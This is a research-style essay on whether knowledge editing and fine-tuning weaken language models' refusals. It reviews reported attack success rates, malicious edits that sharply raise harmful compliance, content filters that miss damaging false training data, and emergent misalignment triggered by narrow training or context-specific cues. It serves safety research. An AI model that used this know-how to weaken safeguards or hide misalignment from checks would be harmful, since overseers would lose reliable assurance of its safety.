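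A single edit also damages some facts more than others. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, trained small models on artificial facts and edited them with ROME. Depending on the model, the edited models still gave the original answer for only 17 to 57 percent of other facts about the edited subject, but for at least 99 percent of facts that shared only the edited relation. Most harmful requests don't mention the edited subject, so if larger models behave similarly, one ordinary edit should hardly affect refusals. Many edits might still affect them through accumulated noise.

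None of these studies measured refusals. They explain how editing destroys general ability, but researchers would have to compare safety and general ability in the same model to learn whether safety falls for the same reason.

### A fall in safety scores without a collapse in ability

Li and colleagues' results for MEMIT on Llama2-7B-chat allow such a comparison, and they don't fit the breakdown view well.

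| Test | Unedited | 50 edits | 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.4516 | 0.4682 | 0.4485 |
| GSM8K | 0.2032 | 0.2039 | 0.1850 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.6134 | 0.6405 | 0.6044 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.3023 | 0.2815 | 0.2472 |

After 100 MEMIT edits, the model had lost slightly more on TruthfulQA than after 50 ROME edits, yet its general scores had barely changed. Models that produce gibberish score about 0.235 on TruthfulQA, so MEMIT had removed roughly four fifths of the chat model's margin over that score. But the model kept nearly all of its margin over guessing on MMLU. The unedited MMLU score may be a little too low, since one MEMIT edit apparently raised it to 0.4715, which a single edit is unlikely to do. Even measured from 0.4715, the model kept about 90 percent of its margin.

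Correct answers on TruthfulQA fell by about 45, from 247 to 202 of its 817 questions. This is probably more than chance variation in the questions. Even if the two models had no correct answers in common, the least favourable case, the fall would be 45/√(247 + 202), or 2.1 standard errors, and any overlap would make it more significant. But this is one of dozens of comparisons in the study, and it comes from a single run with one set of a hundred edits. A different set might have produced a smaller fall.

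The base version of Llama2-7B shows a similar split after 100 MEMIT edits, with TruthfulQA falling from 0.2521 to 0.1922 and MMLU only from 0.4587 to 0.4428. This is not an independent replication, because both models received the same edits. But a model that was merely breaking down should drift towards 0.235, the TruthfulQA score of a model producing gibberish, and stay there. The base model scored well below that, so it seems to have come to favour false answers.

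A more serious problem with using TruthfulQA as a proxy for safety is that a hundred false CounterFact edits could lower a truthfulness score without affecting refusals. The chat model's 2.8-point fall on ToxiGen was within sampling error, and ToxiGen scores are misleading once a model breaks.

A defender of the breakdown view could also reply that abilities need not decline at the same rate. In the base model, the same 100 MEMIT edits cut the GSM8K score by about a third and the MMLU score by only 3 percent. Truthfulness might be fragile, as arithmetic is. The reply is reasonable, but it conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that editing affects all abilities about equally. It also removes the view's main practical attraction, which was that a good MMLU score could be taken as assurance that an edited model is still safe.

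The Mistral models fit the view better. Mistral-7B-Instruct stayed close to its original scores on TruthfulQA (0.3807) and MMLU (0.5328) after 50 MEMIT edits, but both scores had collapsed after 100 (to 0.2350 and 0). Li and colleagues did not test it between 50 and 100 edits, so they could have missed a stage at which only the safety score had fallen.

General breakdown clearly explains the loss of safety after enough edits, because a model that can only produce random characters can't refuse anything. The explanation is less convincing for models that still work. To distinguish an early general decline from specific damage to safety, researchers would need to measure refusal directly and compare the edits with other weight changes that reduce general ability by the same amount.

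## The view that edits disturb safety features nobody protects

Protecting a model's facts does not necessarily protect its refusals. MEMIT relies on a Wikipedia sample for this protection, and Suresh and Hariharan point out that AlphaEdit computes its protected directions once, from a fixed sample of knowledge. Neither sample has to include harmful requests. If refusal depends on directions that barely appear in these samples, edits could weaken it while edit success and general ability stay high.

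Earlier warnings about editing focused on other dangers. In 2025, Youssef and colleagues wrote about deliberate misuse and described the side effects on a model's abilities as fixable with minor modifications.

### How an edit reaches a harmful request

Suppose that keys have only two dimensions. An edit has the key (1, 0) and must change the layer's output for that key by r. The simplest such update is r(1, 0), which multiplies r by the first coordinate of any key. If a user then makes a harmful request whose key is (0.6, 0.8), the layer's output for that request moves by 0.6r. So if r pushes the model towards "Paris", the harmful request gets 60 percent of that push, even though it has nothing to do with the edited fact.

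The update r(1, −0.75) would have avoided this. It also produces r for the key (1, 0), but for the harmful request it produces (0.6 − 0.6)r, which is zero. The editor can find this update only if the harmful request's key is among the protected inputs. However, it changes the output for an input with the key (0, 1) by −0.75r, which the first update left unchanged.

Protecting some inputs can therefore shift the disturbance onto others. This may matter for AlphaEdit, which confines its changes to directions that its sample hardly uses. If refusals rely on those directions, AlphaEdit could be better than MEMIT at protecting facts but worse at protecting safety. That would help to explain why AlphaEdit has the larger effect on safety in the experiment described below, even though Cao and colleagues found that its edits respond to one another's keys much less than MEMIT's do.

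Real keys have thousands of dimensions, and most of them overlap far less than the two in this example. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the fraction p of an edit's change that reaches an unrelated key k, where kᵢ is the edit's own key:

p(kᵢ, k) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹k / kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ

In the two-dimensional example, with C equal to the identity matrix, p is 0.6. Hu and colleagues calculated p between pieces of knowledge in models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. The values averaged zero and most were very close to it, but a few were much larger. Larger models generally had smaller values.

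Hu and colleagues write that interference from successive edits accumulates linearly, but an average overlap of zero suggests slower growth. Positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so if the edits are otherwise unrelated, the total shift should grow with the square root of their number. Four thousand edits would then disturb a typical request about twice as much as one thousand. Because a few overlaps are large, a handful of edits could cause most of the shift for any one request. Hu and colleagues, too, measured overlaps only between facts.

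These shifts can make a model comply more often even though a push towards "Paris" is not a push towards answering harmful questions. One reason is that most answers are safe to begin with, so random reversals make more answers unsafe than safe. Of 700 harmful questions, the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer about 614 safely and 86 unsafely. If edits reversed 3 percent of the verdicts in each group at random, about 18 answers would become unsafe and 3 would become safe, raising ASR by about 2 points. A small rise therefore does not show that edits damage anything specific to safety.

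### Attack success rates after harmless edits

The main evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who made sequential CounterFact edits to two safety-trained models. They edited layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and layers 7 to 10 of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and measured ASR after every 500 edits. The table gives the results in percent.

| Edits | Llama: NSE | Llama: MEMIT | Llama: AlphaEdit | Qwen: NSE | Qwen: MEMIT | Qwen: AlphaEdit |
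|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 500 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 12.3 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| 1,500 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 16.7 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| 2,000 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 21.0 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 14.0 |
| 2,500 | 16.4 | 14.9 | 17.9 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 12.6 |
| 3,000 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 13.4 | 9.7 | 15.6 |
| 3,500 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 17.4 | 10.7 | collapsed |

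On Llama, the results look much as this view predicts. Edit success never fell below 99.0 percent with any of the three methods, so checking only whether the edits had worked would have revealed no problem. Specificity fell, which shows that the edits were affecting neighbouring facts, but it was a poor guide to safety. Between 500 and 2,500 edits, MEMIT lost 12.5 points of specificity and its ASR rose by 2.5 points, while AlphaEdit lost only 3.8 points of specificity and its ASR rose by 5.6. SAME, which also protects safety features, kept Llama's ASR between 12.0 and 12.6 percent.

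The Qwen results fit an explanation based on general breakdown at least as well. By 3,500 edits, edit success had dropped to 87.8 percent with NSE and 86.5 percent with AlphaEdit, the two methods that raised ASR most. MEMIT still had an edit success of 97.4 percent, and its ASR had barely changed. Qwen also seems to have lost general ability before it lost safety. After 1,000 edits, its MMLU score was 0.47 with AlphaEdit, compared with 0.61 with NSE and 0.64 with MEMIT. Yet the AlphaEdit model's ASR was 9.6 percent, almost the same as before editing.

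Wang and colleagues measured MMLU only at 1,000 edits, when all three edited Llama models scored 0.57. A score for Llama at 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, where its ASR was highest, would best distinguish damage to safety from general decline.

Suresh and Hariharan's results partly fill this gap, because they tracked MMLU alongside XSTest as they applied AlphaEdit to Llama3-8B. Both scores are F1.

| Edits | MMLU | XSTest |
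|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 4,000 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

For the first 3,000 edits, the XSTest score fell while MMLU held up, as this view predicts. Wang and colleagues saw ASR peak at about the same number of edits. But the early dip in XSTest could come from the model refusing harmless prompts. The scores are also noisy, since MMLU rose by 0.07 across a thousand edits that are unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge.

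The return to 0.84 at 5,000 edits is harder to explain, since accumulated drift should not disappear, and the score may be an error. In a separate CounterFact test at 5,000 edits, the same method and model had an edit success of only 49 percent, about what guessing would give. It would be odd for a model in that state to match the unedited model's XSTest score. The two results may come from different runs.

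Wang and colleagues' other tests with only harmless edits stopped at 1,000 edits, and most of the rise in ASR on CounterFact came after that point. After 1,000 ZsRE edits, ASR was between 13.0 and 14.4 percent on Llama and between 9.3 and 12.1 percent on Qwen, depending on the method. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it was between 11.7 and 13.0 percent after 1,000 CounterFact edits, but the paper doesn't give the rate for the unedited model. NSE's edit success on that model was only 41.5 percent, so its ASR is weak evidence about the effect of successful edits.

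The answers had not become noticeably more severe after 1,000 harmless edits either. Across the three methods, Llama's harmful scores ranged from 1.65 to 1.70, against 1.68 before editing, and Qwen's from 1.35 to 1.48, against 1.38. The paper reports no harmful scores for the later stages, so it is unclear whether the extra unsafe answers at 2,000 edits were detailed instructions or half-hearted replies.

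A few harmful edits did far more damage than thousands of harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues made 5 percent of 1,000 CounterFact edits malicious, AlphaEdit raised Llama's ASR to 45.0 percent, compared with 14.0 percent when none were malicious. Leakage could explain some of this difference. The malicious edits all push the model towards compliance, and because they teach it to agree to harmful requests, their keys probably overlap with those of the test questions. Harmless edits have neither property, which is a reason to expect a much weaker effect.

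### Which increases are larger than chance

The estimate of 700 test questions comes from the paper's percentages. For models edited with 100 harmful questions, nearly every rate given to two decimals is a multiple of one-seventh of a percent, which is one question in 700. For example, 19.71 percent is 138 out of 700, and 56.71 percent is 397 out of 700. A set of 350 questions could produce the first figure but not the second.

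If the answers before and after editing are treated as independent samples, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ is

1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 700)

The table applies this to the highest ASR that each method reached, in percentage points.

| Model and method | Edits | Rise in ASR | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlphaEdit | 2,000 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
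| Llama, NSE | 2,500 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Llama, MEMIT | 2,500 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen, NSE | 3,500 | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen, AlphaEdit | 3,000 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Qwen, MEMIT | 3,500 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

AlphaEdit's peak on Llama is about 61 extra unsafe answers, more than four standard errors above the unedited rate. Chance variation in the answers is very unlikely to explain this increase or NSE's final result on Qwen. MEMIT's increases are within the margin on both models. NSE's increase on Llama barely exceeds the margin and appears only at the last of five measurements, so it is weak evidence. Picking each method's highest rate also exaggerates the increases somewhat.

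Llama's later drop from 21.0 to 17.9 percent under AlphaEdit is within its margin of error of 4.1 points, so it may not need an explanation. Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute it to lost general ability.

Counting the questions whose verdicts changed could narrow these margins. Llama gave 18 more unsafe answers after MEMIT edits, an increase that would be statistically significant if no more than 84 verdicts changed in total, counting both directions.

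The experiment also has no repeated runs, so a few unusual edits could have caused AlphaEdit's peak on Llama. The rates may also not be fully reproducible. For Qwen after 1,000 NSE edits, the paper reports an ASR of 7.4 percent in one place and 9.1 percent in another, with the same edit success and generalization in both. The difference could be due to a second run or a copying error, but it is larger than MEMIT's total increase on Qwen.

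### The precedent in fine-tuning

Researchers already knew that harmless changes to a model's weights could weaken its refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used datasets could reduce safety even when the user had no bad intentions, though harmful data reduced it more.

More recently, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of two models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers. They used a different set of harmful requests and a different judge from Wang and colleagues, so the ASR figures are not directly comparable. The ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent, and its MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are clearer evidence that refusals can fail in a model that has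 kept most of its knowledge, because its ASR rose from 7.3 to 63.6 percent while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3 to 69.7 percent.

The training examples did not need to conflict with safety to weaken refusals. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their effect on the weights resembled that of harmful training data. Training on the 100 least similar examples still raised Llama's attack success rate to 52.7 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for 100 random examples. This supports the idea that general drift in the weights is enough to weaken refusals.

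Their explanation is that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. They tested this on a version of Llama with extra safety training, whose attack success rate had risen from 0 to 59.6 percent after the same fine-tuning. When they translated the state of each layer into the words it favoured, the signal for refusing still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate to 2.1 percent without changing the weights. Ten safety examples were enough to return it to zero.

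Other parts of the evidence are weaker than they look. Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 percent of the model's preference for refusing. They take this as proof that the final layer controls the change, but they calculate the preference from that same state, so replacing it would restore nearly all of the preference wherever the damage had occurred. They also found that the probability of a refusal became 11.2 times more sensitive to changes in the last layer's second feed-forward matrix. This could be a result of the damage rather than its cause, since the measure tends to rise whenever refusals become less likely.

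This explanation does not easily apply to editing. Locate-then-edit methods alter the same kind of matrix, but Wang and colleagues changed it in early and middle layers, far from the final layers that Guo and colleagues blame. An edit could still affect the final layers by changing their inputs, or it could interfere with the model's recognition of harm. As a quick first test of whether that recognition survives, researchers could start an edited model's replies with "I'm sorry". They would also need to try this on harmless requests, because the phrase might make a model refuse anything.

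The location of a weight change may matter more than its size. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which modifying a particular 3 percent of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while modifying a random 3 percent had almost no effect. By Youssef and colleagues' figures, MEMIT changes up to 3.4 percent of the weights. Its small effect on ASR would make sense if refusals don't depend on most of those weights.

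*RefusalGuard* (2026) comes closer to showing damage to safety features directly. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on ten harmful examples, its internal directions associated with refusal shifted and ASR rose. The paper concludes that general forgetting alone does not adequately explain the loss of safety. Harmful training data may work differently from harmless edits, but the same measurement could be made on an edited model. If the refusal directions shifted before MMLU fell, that would be much better evidence for this view than ASR alone.

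Fine-tuning results also suggest why edits do comparatively little harm at first. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change, its attack success rate was 2.4 percent after 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8 percent after 5,000. Its MMLU score fell only from 68.6 to 65.3 percent. Edits also restrict how the weights can change, and Llama's attack success rate likewise rose clearly only after more than a thousand edits.

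## The view that teaching a model what it disbelieves makes it misaligned

A third explanation is that the edits do harm because they are false. Most CounterFact edits require a model to assert something it disbelieves, and learning to do so may make it more dishonest in general. General breakdown and damaged safety features, by contrast, would weaken a model whether its edits were true or false.

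The idea comes from research on emergent misalignment, which occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes models that learned to write insecure code and then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

The training data in these experiments is usually harmful in itself. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire et al., 2026) found that harmless data can have the same effect if the model disbelieves it. Here, "believing" an answer means only that the model assigns it a higher probability than the alternatives, or that the model's internal activations for the answer look like those for other true statements.

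### Wrong answers in four domains

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The model had written these answers itself, following an instruction. The experimenters deleted that instruction before training, so the training data contained only ordinary questions and confident false answers.

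To vary how wrong the model's answers were, the experimenters had it rewrite them three times, making them worse each time. GPT-4.1-mini graded every version from 1 to 10, and the experimenters sorted the answers into five levels with 1,672 questions each. In examples from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid at level 1, in London at level 3 and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at level 5.

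In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4 percent to over 60 percent as the training answers became more wrong, with little loss of general ability. The other three domains showed the same trend. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also measured the model's beliefs with multiple-choice questions that listed the true answer and one wrong answer from each level of wrongness. The less probability the model gave to a level's answers before training, the more misaligned it became after training on them. After training, it stated the wrong answers but still favoured the true ones in the multiple-choice test. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

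However, the levels differ in more than how strongly the model disbelieves them. One of the mathematics problems asks for 90 percent of half of 240, which is 108. The level 5 answer, 240, is closer to this than the level 3 answer, 324, but level 5 counts as worse because its working misreads the question in several places. A model trained on such answers may learn to write confident nonsense, and a judge could mark some of it as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and hides which behaviours have changed. A model with a rate of 60 percent could therefore be malicious or mainly unreliable.

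Some evidence suggests that the model learns dishonesty as well as error. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran the training answers through Qwen2.5-7B before any fine-tuning and measured its activations along persona vectors, which are directions associated with traits such as dishonesty or overconfidence. Within each domain, the activations moved further towards dishonesty as the answers became more wrong, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. But across all twenty sets of training data, dishonesty had almost no correlation with later misalignment (0.05), while the correlation for machiavellianism was 0.78. Dishonesty therefore can't explain why some domains caused more misalignment than others.

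In contrast, the earlier paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became slightly more misaligned on average after training on subtly incorrect advice than on obviously incorrect advice. If disbelief were all that mattered, the obvious errors should have caused more misalignment. The two results may be compatible, because bad advice can hurt the person who follows it, and subtle bad advice may look more like deliberate deception. Still, they suggest that the relationship between wrongness and misalignment depends on the kind of data.

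Qwen2.5-7B had already lost its refusals at the mildest level of wrongness, while its misalignment kept rising with each level. Fine-tuning alone might explain the loss of refusals, since Guo and colleagues greatly weakened the refusals of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training it on 100 everyday instructions and answers. The false answers caused the loss only if a copy trained on correct answers kept its refusals, and the paper's text does not report whether it did.

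### One false fact at a time

A second experiment is closer to knowledge editing, because it changed only one fact in each model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used twelve facts, including the result of the Brexit referendum, the passage of Germany's Cannabis Act and the identity of the largest ocean. They first checked that the model believed each fact, using a truth probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether it treats a statement as true. They dropped the candidate facts that the model didn't believe, all of which were events after its training cutoff.

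For each fact, they wrote 120 questions that did not assume either version of events. Some asked about the fact directly, and others only touched on it. One of the Brexit questions asks whether a phone plan's EU roaming applies on a trip from London to Paris. The model then wrote three sets of answers:

- **True control:** The model described what really happened.
- **Instructed version:** The model followed an instruction to answer incorrectly, on the basis of a stated false claim.
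- **Story version:** The model treated the same false claim as part of a coherent story.

The experimenters again deleted the instructions before training, so the instructed and story versions taught the same false claim through different answers.

Surviving belief is how much of the model's original belief in the true fact remains after training it to state the false version. It correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. Both correlations are high, but they come from few facts. If each is based on twelve points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.35 to 0.93.

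The comparison between the two false versions is better evidence than the correlation because it holds the false claim constant. The story version led the model to believe the claim more deeply, yet made it less misaligned than the other version did. The model was less misaligned with the story version for all twelve facts on the open-ended questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. On a second set of questions, from the UK AI Security Institute, it was less misaligned for eleven, and the two versions tied on a fact about mitochondria.

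That exception is odd because the mitochondria fact had one of the widest gaps on the first set of questions. So the result for any single fact seems to depend heavily on which questions the experimenters ask. For three other facts, the gap on the first set was close to zero.

The two versions also differed in wording, which might account for some of the gap. A classifier that only counted words could distinguish them with 89.3 percent accuracy when trained on other answers about the same facts. Its accuracy fell to 59.6 percent on a fact it had not been trained on, so the differences in wording were mostly specific to each fact. But the instructed answers also moved the model's activations further towards sycophancy on all seven facts the experimenters checked. The instruction to assert a claim without qualification may have made the answers sound compliant, and the model could have learned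 from that tone as well as from the falsehood.

Content filters did not detect the problem. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran 400 answers from each false data set through Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, and through a GPT-4o judge. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25 percent of any set and GPT-4o at most 1.25 percent. On a set of bad medical advice, Llama Guard flagged 75.8 percent and GPT-4o 95.5 percent. The low rates on the false data are unsurprising, since a wrong referendum result is harmless to read, but a developer therefore can't rule out this kind of damage by screening updates for harmful content.

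### Misalignment without more harmful compliance

The misaligned models were not consistently more likely to comply with harmful requests. The table gives their scores on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests where a lower score is safer.

| Fact | Trained on the true version | Trained on the false version |
|---|---|---|
| Brexit referendum | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| German Cannabis Act | 0.038 | 0.018 |

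All of these scores are close to zero, and the results for the two facts go in opposite directions. General knowledge hardly changed either, with MMLU scores within about one point of the original model's. The clearest harm was to instruction following, where the models trained on false versions scored five to eight points below the controls trained on true ones.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, likewise found no strong signal on StrongREJECT after using risky financial advice to make a model misaligned. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly changes how a model answers harmless questions and leaves its answers to harmful ones much the same.

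The view could therefore explain why an edited model gives dishonest or hostile answers in ordinary conversation, but it doesn't explain well the higher attack success rates that Wang and colleagues measured after CounterFact edits. Their results also don't show the expected difference between true and false edits. After 1,000 edits, the attack success rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was no higher with CounterFact's false facts than with ZsRE's true ones.

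Li and colleagues' TruthfulQA scores fit the view better. After 100 false edits with MEMIT, Llama2-7B seemed to favour false answers. Dubiński and colleagues report that emergently misaligned models also lose accuracy on TruthfulQA. But a lower truthfulness score does not necessarily mean that a model is misaligned more broadly. Asking the edited model the open-ended questions from the emergent misalignment studies would help show whether it is.

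### Whether edited models believe their edits

If a model becomes misaligned because it still believes the original fact, the danger of an editing method depends on how deeply it implants the new one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) call this belief depth. They test whether the model uses the new fact in related reasoning, whether it defends the fact under challenge, and whether its activations resemble those for genuine knowledge.

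They tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that really believed this should write the higher temperature into the code for a smart oven, and should allow for extra wear on the ovens when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Slocum and colleagues compared three methods:

- **Prompting:** A system prompt tries to persuade the model of the false fact. The model used the fact in its reasoning but often abandoned it when challenged.
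- **AlphaEdit:** The method edits the fact into the weights. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of the fact but failed to produce a coherent belief.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning:** The model trains on 40,000 generated documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with ordinary web text. This often produced beliefs that survived debate and longer reasoning, except when the fact was obviously false, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

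The variety of the documents seems to matter. When Slocum and colleagues made the documents more varied without changing their number, the model's answers to direct questions barely changed, but it used the false fact much more in indirect reasoning. Locate-then-edit methods use much less information about the fact. MEMIT, for instance, works from a single statement of it, so there is little reason to expect it to change the model's broader beliefs about the world.

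The AlphaEdit result may understate how well AlphaEdit works for ordinary edits, such as teaching a model that the Space Needle is in Paris, which are much simpler than the ones tested. Slocum and colleagues implanted detailed stories, which they had to break into many short subject-and-object statements. They found it hard to keep each statement short while including enough context to link it to the others.

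Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn’t Learn*, tested simpler facts. They edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ZsRE facts, then gave it multiple-choice questions with its original answer and the new one as options. They call it surface compliance when the model writes the new answer to an open question but doesn't choose it from the options. Besides AlphaEdit, they tested RLEdit, which learns its updates through reinforcement learning, and UltraEdit, which needs no training. The table shows how often each model gave the new answer, in percent.

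| Model | Open question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after text supporting the original answer | Multiple choice, after irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 | 17.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 | 69.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 20.0 |

RLEdit shows surface compliance most clearly. It raised the share of new answers by 54 points on open questions but by only 8 points in multiple choice. AlphaEdit raised it by 60 points on open questions and 46 in multiple choice, so on simple facts it seems to change the model's preference as well as its output. These edits corrected the model's mistakes, so a model can fail to adopt a new fact even when it is true.

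AlphaEdit's changes were still fragile. After reading text that supported its original answer, the edited model chose the new one only 5.9 percent of the time, less often than the unedited model did. But models tend to follow whatever text they have just read, so this is not a clean test of belief. When the text supported the new answer, even the unedited model chose it 88.5 percent of the time.

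Gu and colleagues then edited the same facts again, this time to false answers. The AlphaEdit model chose the false answer 56.6 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for each of the other two models. False facts may be harder to implant than true ones, as this view implies, but the second round also had to overwrite the first, which could explain the lower rates. CounterFact edits start from an unedited model, so the same test on CounterFact would give a better estimate of how often an edited model states something it still disbelieves.

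### From fine-tuning to editing

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned all their models with LoRA on question-and-answer pairs, and used only the Qwen and Gemma families. They did not test any locate-then-edit method, so applying their results to MEMIT or AlphaEdit is an inference.

There is good reason to doubt that editing facts with MEMIT makes a model more prone to falsehood in general, as fine-tuning on false answers can. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make all the training answers more likely at once. If every answer is false, a general tendency to say false things improves the fit on every example, so training can reinforce it. MEMIT instead finds a separate target value for each fact and ties the change to that fact's key, so nothing in its formula rewards such a tendency.

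Such a tendency could still arise by accident. Each edit makes the model assert something it disbelieves, and the target values might share a small component that represents doing so. This component would add up over many edits, as noise does in Cao and colleagues' account, so a thousand false edits could have a noticeable effect even if each contributed very little. No one appears to have looked for such a component. Researchers could look for it by comparing the average target value of many false edits with the average for true edits.

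The risk for real updates may also differ from the risk for test edits. A true update can look false to a model trained before the change. For example, the statement that John Ternus runs Apple looks wrong to a model that learned that Tim Cook does. But companies change their chief executives, and nothing in the model's training data rules out a later change. The Space Needle does not move, so an edit that puts it in Paris should be much harder for the model to believe.

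Slocum and colleagues' results support this distinction. They used synthetic documents to implant false events dated after the model's training cutoff. A probe trained to detect false implanted facts could not tell these events from genuine knowledge, though it detected most of the implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge. If ordinary updates are similarly easy to believe, tests with CounterFact would exaggerate this particular danger. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' results can't show whether they do, because the study excluded events after the cutoff.

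Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' use of a truth probe adds some uncertainty, because a probe can class a shallow belief as a deep one. Slocum and colleagues found that standard truth probes mostly classed a false fact as believed when only a system prompt had persuaded the model of it, even though the model often gave up the fact when challenged. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the model's answers, which makes their result less dependent on the probe, but they did not test whether the model would still hold the implanted facts when challenged.

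### Whether emergent misalignment is a robust effect

Rao and colleagues argue that the evidence for emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work suggests. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse this, and the model stayed aligned through the second risky round.

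This apparent recovery depended on the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the experimenters matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. They also failed to reproduce a sudden change in the weights that earlier researchers had linked to the start of misalignment.

The objection mainly concerns how easily misalignment can be reversed and whether it leaves a stable trace in the weights. Rao and colleagues did reproduce the misalignment, and they used one model and mostly one kind of data, so their study is weak evidence against the findings of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. In the single-fact experiment, the instructed version and the true control used the same instructions about length and style, so differences between them are unlikely to come from length.

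*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing the format of the training prompts, without changing their content, can also greatly affect how much misalignment results. This makes comparisons between mathematics and trivia unreliable, because the mathematics data uses worked solutions and the trivia data uses single-sentence answers. Comparisons between levels of wrongness within one domain are less affected, because the format stays the same.

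*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the possibility that the effect is linked to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what a model learned before. The stable MMLU scores in the single-fact experiment are evidence against a general loss of knowledge. But the drop in instruction following could reflect a narrower kind of forgetting, in which the model loses some of what it learned when it was trained to be a helpful assistant.

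A model can also be misaligned without showing it on the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip so that it mentioned a fishing trip instead, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. An edited model might misbehave only when a prompt resembles its edits, so a test of CounterFact edits should include conversations about landmarks, athletes and scientists as well as the standard questions.

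## Which editing methods do the most damage, and whether the best are safe enough

Editing methods differ widely in how many edits a model can take. KN made Llama2-7B produce gibberish within 10 edits, while AlphaEdit reportedly left Llama3-8B's general ability intact after 3,000. On the optimistic view, editing weakens safety only when people use a poor method or make too many edits.

The attack success rates partly support the optimistic view. In Wang and colleagues' tests, neither Llama-3-8B-Instruct nor Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave significantly more unsafe answers after 1,000 harmless edits with NSE, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, whether the facts came from CounterFact or ZsRE. The largest rise was 2.4 points, and with about 700 test questions, a rise of up to about 3.5 points could be due to chance. But the optimistic view holds only if people can reliably tell which methods are good, and if those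 methods stay safe at the number of edits people need.

### AlphaEdit's null-space projection

MEMIT weighs errors on old associations against errors on new facts, so enough new facts can outweigh the old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, avoid this trade-off by ruling out any weight change that would affect a sample of existing knowledge. The method works as follows:

1. Take 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, compute their keys at the layer to be edited, and put the keys side by side in a matrix K₀.
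2. Compute K₀K₀ᵀ. This matrix is much smaller than K₀, but the same weight changes leave both unaffected.
3. Split K₀K₀ᵀ into eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to one another. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the sampled keys use that direction.
4. Discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01, and put the remaining, nearly unused directions in a matrix Û.
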